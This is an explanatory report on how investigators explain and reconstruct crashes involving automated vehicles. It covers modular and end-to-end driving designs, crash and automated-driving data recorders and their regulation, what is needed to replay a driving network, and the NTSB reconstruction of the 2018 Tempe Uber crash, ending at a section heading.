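# Explaining and reconstructing incidents involving autonomous systems, modular and end-to-end

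## How are autonomous systems built, and what must be explained after an incident?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out without a person directing each step. Driverless taxis, some drones and many warehouse robots are examples. When such a machine hurts someone, investigators have to explain why software selected the harmful movement, a problem that older machines rarely posed. This is difficult because much of that software was trained on data rather than written as instructions that an engineer can later point to.

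Investigators use evidence to reconstruct what happened and in what order, including where the car and the pedestrian were, how fast each moved, and when the brakes came on. They also explain why the system behaved as it did, and each explanation applies to a particular level. "The car braked too late" explains the event. "The perception software gave the pedestrian the wrong label" explains a component, and "the training data included few people carrying large boxes" explains the network inside that component. "The company never tested for such cases" explains the organisation. All four can be true of one crash. How much an investigator can explain at each level depends partly on how engineers built the system.

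### One pedestrian, four modules

A modular system divides driving among separate components that pass defined messages to one another. The four most important are perception, prediction, planning and control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) places a sensing layer before these, along with a localisation layer that works out the vehicle's position on a map.

Suppose a car with such a system is travelling at 12 metres per second, about 43 km/h, when a man carrying a large cardboard box walks out from behind a parked van 36 metres ahead. He will be in the car's path in two seconds.

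Each sensor registers him differently, and the raw data does not yet identify him as a person. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a small cluster of points. The cameras return a patch of coloured pixels, and the radar returns a reflection and a speed. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the geometry, cameras the meaning of things such as signs and traffic lights, and radar the velocities, even through rain or fog.

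Perception turns the sensor data into a tracked object. Detection groups the points and pixels into a single object, usually with a box around it. Classification gives the object a label, ideally "pedestrian". Tracking links the box to boxes from earlier moments to estimate the object's direction and speed, here a walking pace toward the lane. Prediction extends the track several seconds forward into one or more likely paths, at least one of which crosses the road. Planning selects a path for the car that keeps clear of the man's, in this case by slowing to a stop. Control converts the planned path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. If the brakes slow the car by 4 metres per second every second, it needs 18 metres to stop, so a prompt command halts it well short of him.

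Every handover in this chain leaves an intermediate output, a readable result produced between sensing and action. An engineer can look up whether there was a box, what label it had and where the system expected the object to go. Handovers also discard information. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, notes that an object detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, without surrounding context that a later module might need. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, give an example of what can be lost: a street with clear road ahead, a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons have ended. The car should not drive through at full speed, even if a perception module reports the free space with perfect accuracy.

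Modular systems can include learned components as well as hand-written ones. Ullrich and colleagues describe a modular architecture in which learned components increasingly perform the modules' tasks, especially detecting objects and predicting what other road users will do. Engineers fix the messages between modules in advance, but a module may use a neural network internally. An investigator who traces a crash to the perception module has narrowed the search, but may then find the same kind of opaque computation there that people associate with end-to-end designs.

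### The same scene in one network

In an end-to-end system, a single network, trained as a whole, maps sensor data to a driving path or control commands. During training, software compares the network's output with the desired driving and adjusts all layers, from the last back to the first, to reduce the difference. Nobody has to specify an object list as an intermediate step.

Kapse describes ALVINN, an early end-to-end network for road following, built in 1989. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range image of 8 by 32, passed them through 29 hidden units, and produced a turn direction from 46 output units. No one had assigned any of the hidden units to represent the road edge or another car. Current networks are vastly larger, but they share that property. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, replaced the whole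 chain from camera input to vehicle actuation with a single neural network and removed thousands of lines of rule-based code.

For the man with the box, this means that pixels go in, pass through the layers as long arrays of numbers, and come out as a path. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write one common form of output as a set of future positions,

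a_t = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_n, y_n)},

and another as three control values, for steering, throttle and brake. If the positions lie half a second apart, a car that holds 12 metres per second has them at intervals of 6 metres. Braking at the rate assumed above shows up as shrinking intervals: 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, then 2.5 metres. Outside the network's internal numbers, those shrinking gaps may be the only trace that the man affected the output at all. They are also ambiguous, because a red light behind him could have produced the same ones.

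Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common two-stage process for training a driving network. The network first learns to imitate competent human drivers, then is trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins and smoother driving. Explaining why the network drove as it did may require examining the examples used in the first stage or the rewards used in the second.

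Researchers disagree about how far this design has displaced the modular one. Ullrich and colleagues call the modular architecture predominant, while Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a decisive transition by 2024–2025. They probably differ partly because the former review research across the field, while the latter concentrate on commercial products, especially Tesla's. The boundary is also blurred, since several important systems don't fit cleanly into either category.

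### Designs in between

One intermediate form keeps recognisable stages but trains them together. The best-known research example is UniAD, from 2023. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it arranges detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning around the final planning objective instead of treating each as a separate goal. The stages communicate through learned arrays of numbers, which *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) calls task queries. These carry more information than a box and a label. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) contrasts this family with earlier end-to-end networks that had no training targets for detection, mapping or motion prediction.

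In such a network, an engineer can still read out a box around the man and a forecast of where he will walk. But the network derives the box from internal numbers that it also passes to the planning stage, which works largely from those numbers and not from the box. The box could be right even if something else in the numbers caused a planning error.

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has put a related design into service. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned numerical representations and are trained end to end, but which also produces structured outputs describing objects, their attributes, and elements of the road layout. Waymo says a separate onboard validation layer checks each path the model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. If such a car struck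 the man with the box, investigators would have to explain both why the model proposed that path and why the validation layer did not block it.

The other intermediate form is the vision-language-action model, which joins a model trained on images and text to a component that produces driving actions. Hu and colleagues express it as

a_t = H(F(x | θ)),

where x stands for the inputs (images, perhaps lidar points, the car's own speed, an instruction such as "turn left"), F for the vision-language model with its learned parameters θ, and H for the part that converts F's result into an action. Many of these models can write text as well. In the example the output might be the shrinking row of positions together with a sentence: a person carrying a box is leaving the pavement, slow down. Text of this kind, which a model writes to state its reasons before or alongside an action, is a reasoning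 trace. Whether it reflects the computation that produced the path is a separate matter.

Hu and colleagues distinguish single-system versions, where the vision-language model issues the action itself, from dual-system versions, where it guides a separate planner that draws the path. Waymo's model leans toward the dual arrangement. In the company's example, a vehicle is burning ahead but the lane beside it is physically clear, and the vision-language component sends a signal that prompts the car to take another route. The categories also overlap in research. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* cites EMMA, a Waymo research model built on Google's Gemini, which turns raw camera data into planned paths, detected objects and road elements all at once.

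### Driver assistance or automated driving

None of this settles whether a human was meant to be watching the road. The usual scale for that comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, restates the levels in plain terms in its crash-reporting rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

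| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed, but not both at once | Stay fully and continuously engaged |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together in some circumstances | Stay fully and continuously engaged |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task in some circumstances | Be ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Performs the whole task in set conditions | Nothing, within those conditions |
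| 5 | Performs the whole task everywhere | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), whose hardware and software perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions.

An automation level applies to the feature in use, so one car can change level several times in a trip. The level depends on the roles the design assigns to the driver and the system, not on what they actually did. In an example from SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. An inquiry into a Level 2 crash must therefore establish both what the software did and whether the driver was attentive and had time to intervene.

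At Level 4, the passengers' conduct is largely irrelevant to explaining an incident, but other people's conduct may still matter. A test vehicle often carries a safety driver, and NHTSA classes the system as an ADS whether or not one is present. A driverless vehicle may also receive remote assistance, which Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation* describes as information or advice from a person elsewhere, not remote steering or braking.

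The labels can mislead. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe supervised versions of Tesla's software that carry out the entire driving task on the way to a destination while the driver remains responsible. The industry often calls this category "L2++", which is not a level on SAE's scale. Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin used the same end-to-end architecture, so knowing the network's design does little to establish who had the duty to watch. NHTSA notes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that some companies had reported Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2.

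### Four questions about one crash

An inquiry may ask any of four questions:

1. What happened?
2. Which part failed?
3. Why did that part behave as it did?
4. What would have prevented the harm?

If the modular car's braking command instead comes two seconds after the man with the box appears, the car has already covered 24 metres and has 12 left. It hits him at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h.

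To determine what happened, an investigator needs positions, speeds and times from video, the car's motion data and marks on the road. This evidence establishes the two-second delay and the speed of impact, but not where the delay arose.

That requires the logged intermediate outputs. Suppose they contain a box around the man almost from the start, labeled "static object" until just before the brakes came on. The fault then lies in classification, because the prediction module followed its specification when it forecast no movement for a static object, and that forecast left the planner with nothing to avoid.

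The investigator can't determine from a log of labels why the classifier produced that label. That requires the exact version of the network that was running, its training data, and some experiments. For example, the investigator could edit the cardboard box out of the recorded images and run them through the classifier again. If the label changes to "pedestrian", the box probably contributed to the error, and the investigator should then check how many people with boxes the training data contained.

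Showing how an incident could have been prevented requires evidence about something that did not happen. If the correct label comes one second sooner, the car stops 6 metres short. If the label is just as late but the car brakes twice as hard, it stops 3 metres short. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second instead of 12, with the same late label and gentle braking, it stops 3.5 metres short. Only the first remedy changes the part that failed. Investigators who treat the second and fourth questions as the same will overlook the other two remedies.

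Hand arithmetic is enough to analyze an incident on a straight road with one pedestrian. For harder cases, researchers use simulation. The method in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) reruns a crash scene many times, changing randomly chosen elements, and keeps the smallest sets of changes that alter the outcome.

If the same car runs on a single end-to-end network instead, the investigator has the same evidence about what happened and can still rerun the scene with changes. But there is no log of labels unless the designers kept intermediate outputs. Without that log, the investigator can't name any component smaller than the whole network in answer to the second question, so it becomes the same as the third.

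The people and institutions that investigate crashes do not all want the same answers. Lars Kunze of the Oxford Robotics Institute, writing for the University of York, uses a fatal crash to distinguish between what the car might have explained to its driver beforehand, what developers would need to find the bug, and what regulators would need for their investigation.

Safety boards try to establish the probable cause of an accident and how to prevent a recurrence, and they look well beyond the software. After a test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board examined the limits of the driving system, the oversight of the safety driver, the company's safety culture and government policy on testing, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*. In April 2026 the board listed two inquiries into Waymo cars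 as ongoing, one into a car that passed a school bus loading students in Austin and the other into a car that struck a nine-year-old in Santa Monica.

Defect regulators want to know whether a vehicle or its software poses an unreasonable safety risk across the fleet, so NHTSA looks for common patterns and systematic problems in crash reports. Manufacturers want to find out what to change, and whether the change will work without causing other problems. Courts have to decide whether a person or company is legally responsible for a particular harm.

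## What do autonomous systems record about an incident?

Each of these inquiries depends on what the machine and devices around it happened to record. A crash involving a driverless car can leave five kinds of record: a few seconds of motion data in the crash recorder, a log of the driving system's state, the developer's engineering logs, the files of any remote assistance, and footage from cameras unrelated to the car. Regulations specify the first two in detail. Most of what an engineer would need to explain the software's behavior is in the engineering logs, and the developer largely decides what to keep in them.

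### The event data recorder

An event data recorder (EDR) stores a few seconds of vehicle motion and control data around a crash. Ordinary cars have carried them for years, usually inside the airbag control unit. Under the long-standing form of the US rule, an EDR records speed, throttle position and brake use twice a second for the five seconds before impact. During the impact, it records the change in velocity a hundred times a second, along with seat-belt status and airbag timing.

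The US rule sets the trigger at a change in velocity of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. This threshold suits collisions with other cars but can miss collisions with people. The late-braking car hit the man with the cardboard box at 7 metres per second. If the car weighs 1,800 kg and the man and his box weigh 80 kg, conservation of momentum implies that the car slows by about 80/1,880 × 7, or 0.3 metres per second, which is roughly 1 km/h. The EDR might therefore save nothing, even though the man could die. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report by the British research company TRL for the UK government, warn that collisions with pedestrians or cyclists may not trigger a recording, because EDRs typically record only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags.

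The timing can also be less precise than the sampling rate suggests. Under the US rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, a sample labelled "one second before the crash" may come from any moment from 1.1 seconds before the crash to the crash itself. A car travelling at 12 metres per second covers about 13 metres in that time.

Regulators are asking for more detailed crash records. A final rule that NHTSA issued in December 2024 lengthens the pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from 2 samples a second to 10. Manufacturers have lead time to comply, so many cars that crash in the next few years will still hold the shorter record. The UN group that drafts recorder rules chose 10 samples a second over 2 for its next EDR revision in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. Industry objected to the burden, and regulators argued that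 accident reconstruction needed the detail. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, according to the German road research institute BASt, the higher rate reduces timing uncertainty from 500 milliseconds to 100 for yaw rate, the speed at which a car rotates about its vertical axis. The example car travels 6 metres, a third of its stopping distance, in 500 milliseconds.

A better EDR would still show only that the car slowed late, because it would not record the man or the label "static object". UNECE's existing rule, *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), also leaves out the vehicle's identity and location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the crash, so investigators must match the record to a particular crash by other means.

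### The recorder for automated driving

A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records some of what the EDR omits. IEEE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2023) defines it as a device or function that stores "timestamped flags" in vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. Each flag records that the driving system switched on or off, asked a person to take over, began a fallback manoeuvre, or detected a collision or a severe fault. Flags have no sampling rate because the DSSAD adds one only when such an event occurs.

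Newer designs add a continuous recording (a time series) of data such as vehicle motion and sensor information around a trigger. To capture the seconds before a collision, the device must keep overwriting a short buffer and save its contents when the trigger occurs.

The flags are good evidence of who was driving, but their timing can be imprecise. UN Regulation No. 157, the earlier rule on automated lane keeping, requires timestamps accurate to within one second. That is enough if the system had been on for ten minutes, but too coarse to establish who was driving at impact if the driver grabbed the wheel just before it.

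On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems. The rules require vehicles to carry a DSSAD, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists the two parallel texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Countries that approve vehicles before sale can apply the UN Regulation directly, while countries implement the Global Technical Regulation through their own rule-making.

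The Regulation is not yet in force and can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the contracting parties six months to object, and the Regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month.

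*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, lists the main recording duties in the draft global text: protection against manipulation, retrieval through an electronic interface, standard formats, and information from the manufacturer on how to interpret the data. Later guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lets manufacturers store the data on or off the vehicle if people can retrieve it through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. There is a separate dispute over who may retrieve the data.

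The drafters did not decide until the last months whether the recorder had to store images, and the spring drafts left the relevant field blank. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 proposal that made visual images mandatory from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. The documents indicate that the final text kept this requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May amendment inserted "Mandatory" in the first row of a table in the recorder annex and removed the brackets that had marked two of the annex's paragraphs as provisional. The row is almost certainly the one for images, because the April proposal concerned the same annex and empty field. The UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted the amendment, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describes the changes, including revised data-recording specifications, as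 part of the final June version. A matching proposal covered the global text.

Fourteen seconds would be enough for the example crash. The man appeared about 3.3 seconds before impact, so the images would cover his arrival and the empty road before it. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), the outline of a talk Chen was to give the day after the adoption, calls resolution an unresolved question. It also says that the images are meant to give investigators context, not to replicate what the driving system perceived. An image in which any human viewer recognises a man with a box helps to establish that he was visible, but it may differ considerably from the image that reached the classifier.

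In February 2026, the same UN drafting group approved a definition of "detected objects", which is the closest thing in the rules to an intermediate output. In a modular car, the recorder could copy the perception module's list of objects, including the wrong label. An end-to-end network may have no such list. A network like UniAD does produce one, but its planning stage may not have relied on it.

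There was also disagreement about what should trigger the recorder. A recorder triggered only by a collision keeps no time series if the car stops just short of the man, even though the same labelling error occurred. Late in 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Carmakers and suppliers responded with their own position paper, according to document titles on GlobalAutoRegs. By March 2026 the drafting group had put near misses into a second phase of work and wanted the concept and its contribution to safety clarified first.

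The existing EDR triggers for heavy vehicles include any sudden deceleration and the vehicle's last stop. Carmakers and suppliers reasonably argued in GlobalAutoRegs' *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that these are unreliable signs of a crash, and that the deceleration trigger is too sensitive for a device that must store time series over several months. They preferred triggering on detected collisions, together with either an airbag-related trigger or a new independent one.

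### The United States and China

US federal law is less strict about recorders. The original EDR rule, as published on govinfo, standardised what EDRs record because manufacturers were increasingly installing them voluntarily. It did not require anyone to install one, and the longer record in the 2024 rule likewise applies only to vehicles that have an EDR. Adopting the global text does not by itself change US law, and Sidley noted early in 2026 that the country had no federal regulation specific to automated driving systems.

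SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a voluntary standard that partly overlaps with the DSSAD, sets a minimum list of data elements and a common output format. Its rationale is that without a human driver, the driving system may hold the only account of a collision.

China regulates recorders through mandatory national standards, which carry the prefix GB. GB 39732-2020 sets requirements for EDRs. GB 44497-2024, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers data recording systems for automated driving, including what they must record, how investigators read out the data, information security, and survival in a crash. At a UN session in January 2026, China's representative said the country's regulation on automated driving was based on the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer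 of driverless cars must already meet a recorder standard in China and will have to meet one under the UN Regulation from 2027 at the earliest. In the United States, it must follow a federal format only if it chooses to install an EDR.

### Developers' logs, remote assistance and outside cameras

A developer's own logs can record much more than any of these devices. They may contain raw sensor data, the intermediate outputs of each stage, the messages between modules, and the software version running at the time. Each data stream has its own rate. Euro NCAP's *On Road Evaluation Sensing System and Guidance* describes the test rig that the European safety-rating body uses for road evaluation, with cameras that run at 20 to 30 frames a second and a lidar that turns ten times a second.

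The period a log covers depends on the developer's policy. A test car may log a whole trip, while a car in commercial service may keep only the minutes around a contact, a hard stop or a request for help. PX4, open-source autopilot software for drones, logs by default from when the operator arms the motors until they are disarmed. Robots built on ROS 2, a common open-source framework, can save messages between components in files called bags and play them back later, but someone has to choose which messages to save.

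For a modular system, investigators can usually use these logs to find where an error entered. The log from the Tempe test car, for example, preserved the changing labels that the software gave the pedestrian. Investigators can't use such logs to learn why a network chose a label or to recover a data stream that wasn't saved. The software version takes up only a few bytes and is easy to overlook. Developers update their fleets often, so an engineer who has everything except the version may spend weeks testing a network that was not in the car.

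Remote-assistance logs record the part of a decision made outside the vehicle. A useful log holds the time of the request and the reason for it, the images that reached the remote worker, the worker's answer, and the time the car received it. Recording starts with the request and lasts for the session. Only the video has a natural sampling rate. Accurate timestamps matter because a picture that arrives a second late from a car moving at 12 metres per second shows the scene from 12 metres back. Even a complete log can't show what the worker noticed in the picture.

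These records get less attention from regulators than the ones inside the car. Consumer Reports (2026), the US consumer organisation, asked NHTSA to require crash reports to record whether anyone used remote assistance or remote operation. It also asked for them to include whether the car had left its permitted operating conditions, whether a relevant system had failed, and whether the car had asked a person to intervene or begun a fallback manoeuvre. If a report recorded the use of remote assistance, an investigator would at least know that a second log exists.

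Most cameras in shops, doorbells, buses and other drivers' cars record continuously, without needing a trigger, and overwrite old footage after some days or weeks. At 15 frames a second, the example car moves 0.8 metres between frames, which is close enough to estimate its speed if the investigator can measure fixed points in the scene. The camera's clock may be wrong by minutes, and the parked van may hide the man from view. The footage contains nothing about the software, but it is useful because the manufacturer didn't produce it and because it may exist even when the EDR never triggered.

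### Thirty seconds of data

These records differ so much in size that size affects what people keep. The table is based on four cameras at 720p, the resolution of the Euro NCAP rig, and one 128-beam lidar. The remaining figures are assumptions, chosen to be typical.

| Record | Assumptions | Each second | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cameras, uncompressed | 1,280 × 720 pixels, 3 bytes a pixel, 30 frames a second | 332 MB | 10 GB |
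| One lidar | 128 beams, 1,800 directions a turn, 10 turns a second, 16 bytes a point | 37 MB | 1.1 GB |
| Four cameras, compressed | 5 megabits a second each | 2.5 MB | 75 MB |
| List of tracked objects | 50 objects, 80 bytes each, 10 times a second | 40 kB | 1.2 MB |

The uncompressed video is about 8,300 times the size of the object list. Ten hours of it would fill 12 terabytes, so a car in daily service can hardly keep all of it. The list is tiny because the perception system has already discarded nearly all the information in the video. The list would preserve the label "static object" and the man's position, but an engineer needs the pixels to edit the cardboard box out of the scene and run the classifier again.

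CLEPA, the European association of automotive suppliers, welcomed the UN rules in *Shaping the standard* but questioned whether the DSSAD requirements were proportionate. It warned that retaining non-essential data would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicle designs and create compliance bottlenecks. US carmakers, through the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), named data infrastructure for the DSSAD among the main costs of the global text and raised privacy concerns about making location data available through the car's infotainment screen.

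CLEPA's statement gives no figures, but storage inside the car looks cheap on the table's assumptions. Fourteen seconds of compressed video from four cameras takes up 35 MB. One trigger a day for six months would produce 6.3 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card. CLEPA's objection is stronger for a manufacturer that uploads everything. A million such cars would send it 6.3 petabytes over the same period, and an over-sensitive trigger could multiply that several times. Memory that survives a fire also costs more, and in February 2026 the UN drafting group had still not agreed on whether to require it.

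Chen and Hynd argue for a fuller record, but with limits. Their team asked collision investigators to sort the available data elements into "must haves" and "nice to haves", checked them against existing standards, and tested the list on plausible invented incidents. They wanted enough data to compare what the system planned with what it did and with what the manufacturer had claimed in its safety case. This is more demanding than showing who was driving. It also favours recording somewhat too much, since nobody can recover a clip that the car never saved, while a manufacturer can delete surplus clips later.

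### An ethical black box for robots

Outside road transport, few rules of this kind exist. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant information about the machine's internal state. The recorder is "ethical" because, they argued, without it nobody could reliably discover why a robot caused an accident or hold anyone accountable for it.

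In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published a draft open standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. It describes a device or software module, for robots that interact with people, such as companions or toys, that securely stores operational data: what the sensors registered, what the actuators did, and which decisions the controller made. These records are meant to help investigate near misses as well as accidents. The UN drafting group has yet to decide whether to cover near misses for cars. The draft standard was published for comment and has no legal force.

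Decisions are harder to record than movements. An EDR could establish that a care robot's arm moved at a certain moment, and an ethical black box could add that the controller had selected "hand over cup" just before. This works if the controller chooses from a set of named actions, as the controllers of many social robots do. A network that turns camera images straight into joint movements has no named action to record, so its recorder would store only inputs and outputs. Investigators would have to run the network again to learn anything about what happened in between.

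### What it takes to run the network again

Replaying a modular system can be cheap. An engineer who has the recorded object list can feed it to the planner and see whether the planner brakes, without touching a single image. The 1.2 MB list is enough for that test, along with the planner's other inputs, such as the map and the car's speed. An end-to-end network offers no such entry point unless its designers built one. The replay has to start from the sensor data, and it needs several things that no EDR or DSSAD is designed to hold:

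- The exact weights, meaning the learned numbers inside the network. A version name is enough only if the developer has archived the matching file.
- The preprocessing code. Software crops, resizes and colour-corrects each image before the network receives it, and a small change there alters every input.
- The calibration of that particular car, which fixes where each sensor sits and points. With a camera angle wrong by one degree, an object 36 metres away appears to be about 0.6 metres from its true position.
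- The internal state carried from earlier frames. Many driving networks combine the current image with a memory of previous ones. A replay that begins 7 seconds before impact with an empty memory may differ from the original drive until the memory has filled, and if the network retains information for longer than that, the difference may never disappear.
- Random seeds, the starting values for any random numbers that the software uses. Some planners draw several candidate paths at random and pick one, so a different seed can produce a different path from identical images.

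The system should also record timing, because if the computer was overloaded and dropped a frame, the replay must drop the same frame. Hardware can matter too, because processors round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The difference is usually harmless, but it may change which path the system chooses when two candidates have almost equal scores.

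The compulsory DSSAD images are a poor substitute for the original input. They may be compressed, have a lower resolution and come from fewer cameras, and they don't include the lidar and radar data. An engineer can still run them through the network, but if the network now brakes for the man, it may be because the images are different.

Recording the path that the network produced at the time helps with all of this and adds little to the log. The engineer can then replay the drive with nothing altered and compare the new path with the logged one. If the two already differ, the replay can't support a claim about what the car would have done without the cardboard box.

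## How do investigators rebuild the sequence of events?

Investigators usually start by putting the surviving records in order and working out what the machine sensed, computed and did at each moment, rather than by rerunning the software. The public files on two pedestrian crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023, are detailed enough to follow this work closely, including where it went wrong.

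### From records to a timeline

Investigators first secure the data, before a device overwrites it or an engineer updates the car. Holding the vehicle also helps. In San Francisco, the police let Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis, take the car back to its premises instead of impounding it, in return for a copy of a 14-second video, according to a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) filed that review with a California regulator, together with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) read both documents closely for *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and, beyond a download from the car, found no mention of a methodical effort to preserve the vehicle's configuration or the communication logs.

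Investigators next align the clocks, because each device keeps its own time. They look for an event that several devices recorded, normally the impact, and set that moment to zero. Suppose a shop camera shows the car hitting the man with the cardboard box at 14:03:21.4, while the car's log records the jolt at 14:01:07.9. The camera is 133.5 seconds ahead of the log, so the investigator subtracts that from every camera time. A later event that both devices recorded would show whether one clock also runs fast. Exponent measured its San Francisco times from the first contact between car and pedestrian, and gave times within two seconds of contact to a hundredth of a second. Even so, Koopman noticed that Exponent's figures had another car stopping anywhere from 0.2 seconds before contact to 0.4 seconds after it.

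Investigators then set out inputs (what the sensors registered), internal states (labels, tracks, forecasts and plans) and actions (commands and motion) side by side on the timeline. They look for points where one of these changes but the next does not. If lidar returned points from a person but the software registered no object, the fault is in perception. If the software registered an object in the car's path but the brakes stayed off, either a later stage failed or a rule delayed braking.

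Investigators compare all this with evidence the driving software did not produce, such as damage, resting positions, other devices' records and what a person can see at the site. Finally, they look for the design rule behind each step. These rules are found in specifications, source code and engineers' memories, but rarely in logs.

### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit by street lights. An operator sat behind the wheel, but the software had been driving for 19 minutes.

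The table condenses the one in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted to metric.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Forecast and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Static |
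| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between next lane and static |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
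| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 63 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

Radar detected the woman when she was about 107 metres away, which left ample time to respond. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The car tracked an object for more than four seconds without planning any response, then recognised an emergency and still did not brake hard. From the log alone, a reader might suspect a broken brake line or a frozen computer.

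The speed column shows the car slowing from 72 to 65 km/h over the last seconds. The software had generated this slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact because the route turned right at the next junction. If a crash recorder had stored only speed and braking, investigators could easily have mistaken the slowdown for a late response to the woman.

### The rules behind the log

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the factual report behind the table, explains that when the perception software changed an object's label, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to forecast its path. If the woman walked at 1.4 metres per second, two positions a second apart would have shown her 1.4 metres closer to the car's lane, but the system ignored the earlier position each time her label changed. The table lists five separate label changes, and several more took place between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds.

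The forecast also depended on the goal, if any, that the software assigned to each label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane generally got the goal of following that lane. An "other" object got no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was in the car's way. Whichever label the woman received, the software therefore forecast that she would stay out of the car's path, until she was in front of it. Keeping the tracking history might not have fixed this by itself. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some history, but it still forecast that she would travel along the next lane.

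Three further rules explain why the car did not brake. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking (jerk) faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software recognised an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this second began. Uber said it added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the second was up, the car would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, without braking hard to lessen the impact.

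The jerk limit mattered too, though the one-second delay gets most of the attention. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within both of Uber's limits, it would still have hit the woman at about 50 km/h instead of 63, because the braking force would have taken most of that time to build up. With the jerk limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 35 km/h.

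These rules explain what the software did with its labels, but not why it chose them. NTSB writes that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. But it also writes that the software could identify people outside crosswalks as pedestrians and just didn't assign them a goal of crossing. The crosswalk rule explains the bad forecasts well but the series of wrong labels rather poorly, and the report doesn't explain what in the sensor data or the classifier produced those labels.

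Investigators could ask about tracking history because Uber's engineers had built it as a separate function and could describe it. An end-to-end network would have had no such rule to look up, so someone would have had to run experiments to discover any tendency to discard earlier positions.

### Checking Tempe against the street

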